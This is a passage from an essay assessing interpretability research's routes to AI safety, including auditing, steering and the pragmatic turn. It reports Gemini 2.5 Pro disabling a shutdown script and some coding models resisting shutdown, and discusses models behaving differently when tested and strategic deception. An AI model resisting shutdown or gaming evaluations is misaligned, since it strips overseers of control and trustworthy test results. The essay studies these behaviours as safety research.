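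The team learned more from trying practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this seems to have been mostly false. Results on making models forget information were also poor. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but other methods usually work better once researchers know what they want to find. This is compatible with OpenAI's experience, since Wang's team used sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses and reported faster progress than with simpler methods.

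Sometimes the team didn't need a model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so Segerie's baseline objection was right for Gemini. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted, so confusion may not explain every model's behaviour.

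Other methods have also worked better than interpretability in many attempts to control models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, cites AxBench, a comparison in which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

An explanation can also look convincing and be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard analyses, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Similarly, several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised neural networks, which have not learned anything.

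If a method gives plausible explanations for both trained and untrained networks, an explanation's plausibility is almost no evidence that it is correct. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report its uncertainty. The steering results above are more convincing than a plausible label because steering changed the models' behavior. But steering with an arbitrary pattern might have changed it too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* checks for this by comparing its interventions with matched random ones.

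Nanda now doubts the most ambitious version of auditing. Wiblin reported in the introduction to their 2025 interview that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's team gives several technical reasons. Models appear to store many concepts in overlapping patterns. They can compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. They also now use long chains of reasoning and external tools, so researchers have much more to explain than a single answer. An auditor facing these problems might catch a particular deception but couldn't guarantee that a model is free of deception.

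### Did the routes succeed or fail together?

Two of the remaining routes have produced limited results. For microscope AI, Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study that extracted new chess concepts from a model and found that human players could learn them. For using AI systems to interpret others, Wang's team used OpenAI's o3 model to help describe the features in GPT-4o. This saved labour, but Nanda had in mind trusted systems interpreting more powerful ones.

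| Routes | Best evidence from 2025 or 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model to find problems | Steering of Sonnet 4.5; lens readouts in the audit of Opus 4.6 | Used in practice |
| Auditing a finished model to certify it as safe | Nanda's team still finds near-complete understanding far out of reach | No result found |
| Auditing a training run | Toxic persona feature rising at 5% bad data | Shown in experiments |
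| Use during training | Blocking unwanted concepts; training a model to reflect | Shown in experiments |
| Speeding up safety research, evidence about theorised dangers | Repaired tests of Sonnet 4.5; persona features | Used in practice |
| Predicting future systems, forecasting sudden jumps | None of these studies | Not tested |
| Norms, regulation, trust and culture | None of these studies | Not tested |
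| Microscope AI | Chess concepts taught to people | Shown in experiments |
| AI systems that interpret others | o3 describing features of GPT-4o | Shown in experiments, in a weak form |

A route marked "not tested" has not necessarily failed. For example, none of these studies set out to measure whether interpretability has influenced regulators. The Sonnet 4.5 result appears in two rows, so the table has fewer separate successes than it seems to.

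Most of the successes depend on the fact that a concept often corresponds to a pattern of activity that researchers can read, add or remove. This made it possible to steer Sonnet 4.5, find the toxic persona, block unwanted concepts and build the Jacobian lens. If models didn't store concepts this way, most of these routes would probably have failed together.

The routes that have disappointed also share a requirement: a nearly complete and faithful account of how a model works. Certifying a model as safe requires one, and so does Nanda's ambitious proposal for a training tool that no model can fool. Nobody has such an account of a leading model, and there are few signs that one is close.

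The list was therefore robust in one respect, since several useful routes remained after the ambitious aim was lost. They survived because they turned out to need only partial understanding, and the number of routes had little to do with it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, understood Sonnet 4.5 very incompletely and still found misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. A careful reader in 2022 could have concluded that every kind of auditing needed faithful explanations of the strongest models.

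The record of the interpretability routes since 2022 is a weak test of long lists in general. Interpretability is a single agenda, and its list became well known partly because the field was already popular. Four years is also a short time to judge routes that mostly concern future systems. A model able to hide its goals from these tools may not exist yet, so today's successes could be misleading about how well the tools would work on one.

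Most of the results also come from companies reporting on their own models, and a company has more reason to publicise a successful audit than a useless one. Outsiders can check some of the work. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. This supports the method but doesn't support Anthropic's account of what happened during its audits.

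The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what interpretability researchers would have achieved in behavioural testing or governance instead. Wiblin says the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If a few dozen of them had worked on more realistic tests, for example, Anthropic might have uncovered Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour without steering. The results make it very unlikely that interpretability is worthless, but they can't show that it was the best use of the researchers' time.

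### The pragmatic turn

Nanda announced at the end of November 2025 that his team had changed direction to *pragmatic interpretability*. The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including its own, and newer models had more behaviour worth investigating. Evaluation awareness, for instance, had been mostly a theoretical concern before 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers now work on pragmatic interpretability.

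Researchers choose a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and then pick a *proxy task* they can attempt on current models, such as suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. Researchers can explore instead, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that could confirm what they have found.

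Success on the proxy task can stop being a sign of progress towards the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the new approach but gives this as its main risk, and Nanda's team accepts that the risk is real. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", and still miss every strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to reflect progress towards the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

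Another objection is that pragmatic interpretability has two conflicting standards of success: whether researchers have learned how a model works, and whether some measure, such as the rate of deception, has improved. Working with a model's internals is slow and difficult, so a team that must also beat simpler methods on the measure will often fail. The projects that survive will be those that improved the measure, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. On this view, researchers should commit to one standard.

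This is a serious objection for routes that need real understanding, such as certifying a model as safe. Steering Sonnet 4.5 improved a test but explained little about the model, and a hundred similar successes might not bring certification any closer. However, a proxy task can also test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the deception, then test the prediction. The objection doesn't matter for routes that need only a working tool, because they can use a method without understanding why it works.

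In a comment on the post, Ngo repeated his 2023 objection to choosing research by its theory of impact. He also thought much of AI safety had given up on solving its central problem and was aiming for small improvements instead. Rohin Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from such improvements, and that methods like monitoring a model's reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety.

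Ngo then clarified that he wanted more work that tries to discover something fundamental, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability closer to engineering. He still considered interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI, including the progress that now worries people. I think this is a good reason not to treat curiosity as a substitute for a theory of impact, even if it often leads to better science. Nanda's team doesn't want everyone to change approach. It describes complete reverse engineering as one bet among several, but thinks the field already has more curiosity-driven work than it needs.

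Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by whether it is *actionable*, meaning that it leads people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. They then ask how precisely the work specifies the action and how well the action has been tested. A paper does well on both criteria if it gives a method for removing a dangerous behaviour and shows that the method beats prompting and further training on a realistic model, and badly if it says only that its findings "could inform safety research".

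The field does not yet fully meet this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable, even though the authors had chosen a workshop on that subject.

This proposal would improve a list of theories of impact, because whoever writes the list would have to name a decision and the person who makes it for each route. It also partly accounts for the baseline, since the decision has to be one that people would not have made anyway. But the new decision may not be better, for example if a false alarm prompted it. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research can have value before it leads to any action, so a funder still has to decide how long to wait for one.

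### Dropped on evidence, or a new rationale?

Researchers tried the ambitious route, found that it was going badly, and moved to others. This pragmatic turn could show that having several routes made the case for interpretability robust, but it could also suggest motivated search, because the same people are still studying models' internals and now have a different reason for it.

Several facts favour the sympathetic reading. The team made a prediction about sparse autoencoders, found it was mostly wrong and gave that work lower priority. Nanda publicly lowered his expectations for a field he had helped to start, which was probably not easy for him. The team's projects have also changed, and the study of Gemini's resistance to shutdown used none of the techniques interpretability researchers are known for. A team that only wanted to justify its old methods would have little reason to publicise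 a case where those methods were unnecessary.

Other facts support the suspicious reading. The post's question is how people with interpretability experience can do the most good, so it starts with the researchers and then looks for problems that suit them. It lets researchers explore freely and choose the proxy task afterwards, which makes it easier to find a use for whatever they found. It also widens the field to include any work that uses a model's internals or explains its behaviour. By the team's own definitions, steering Sonnet 4.5 used internals but wasn't interpretability, because its purpose was to control the model. Counting it as a success for the 2022 list therefore credits the old agenda with work that only partly belongs to it.

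I think the evidence changed which methods the team uses. It is much harder to tell whether it would also have led these researchers to leave interpretability if that had been the better choice. The post says that people whose projects don't use the field's particular strengths should perhaps do something else, but nobody has reported how many took that advice.
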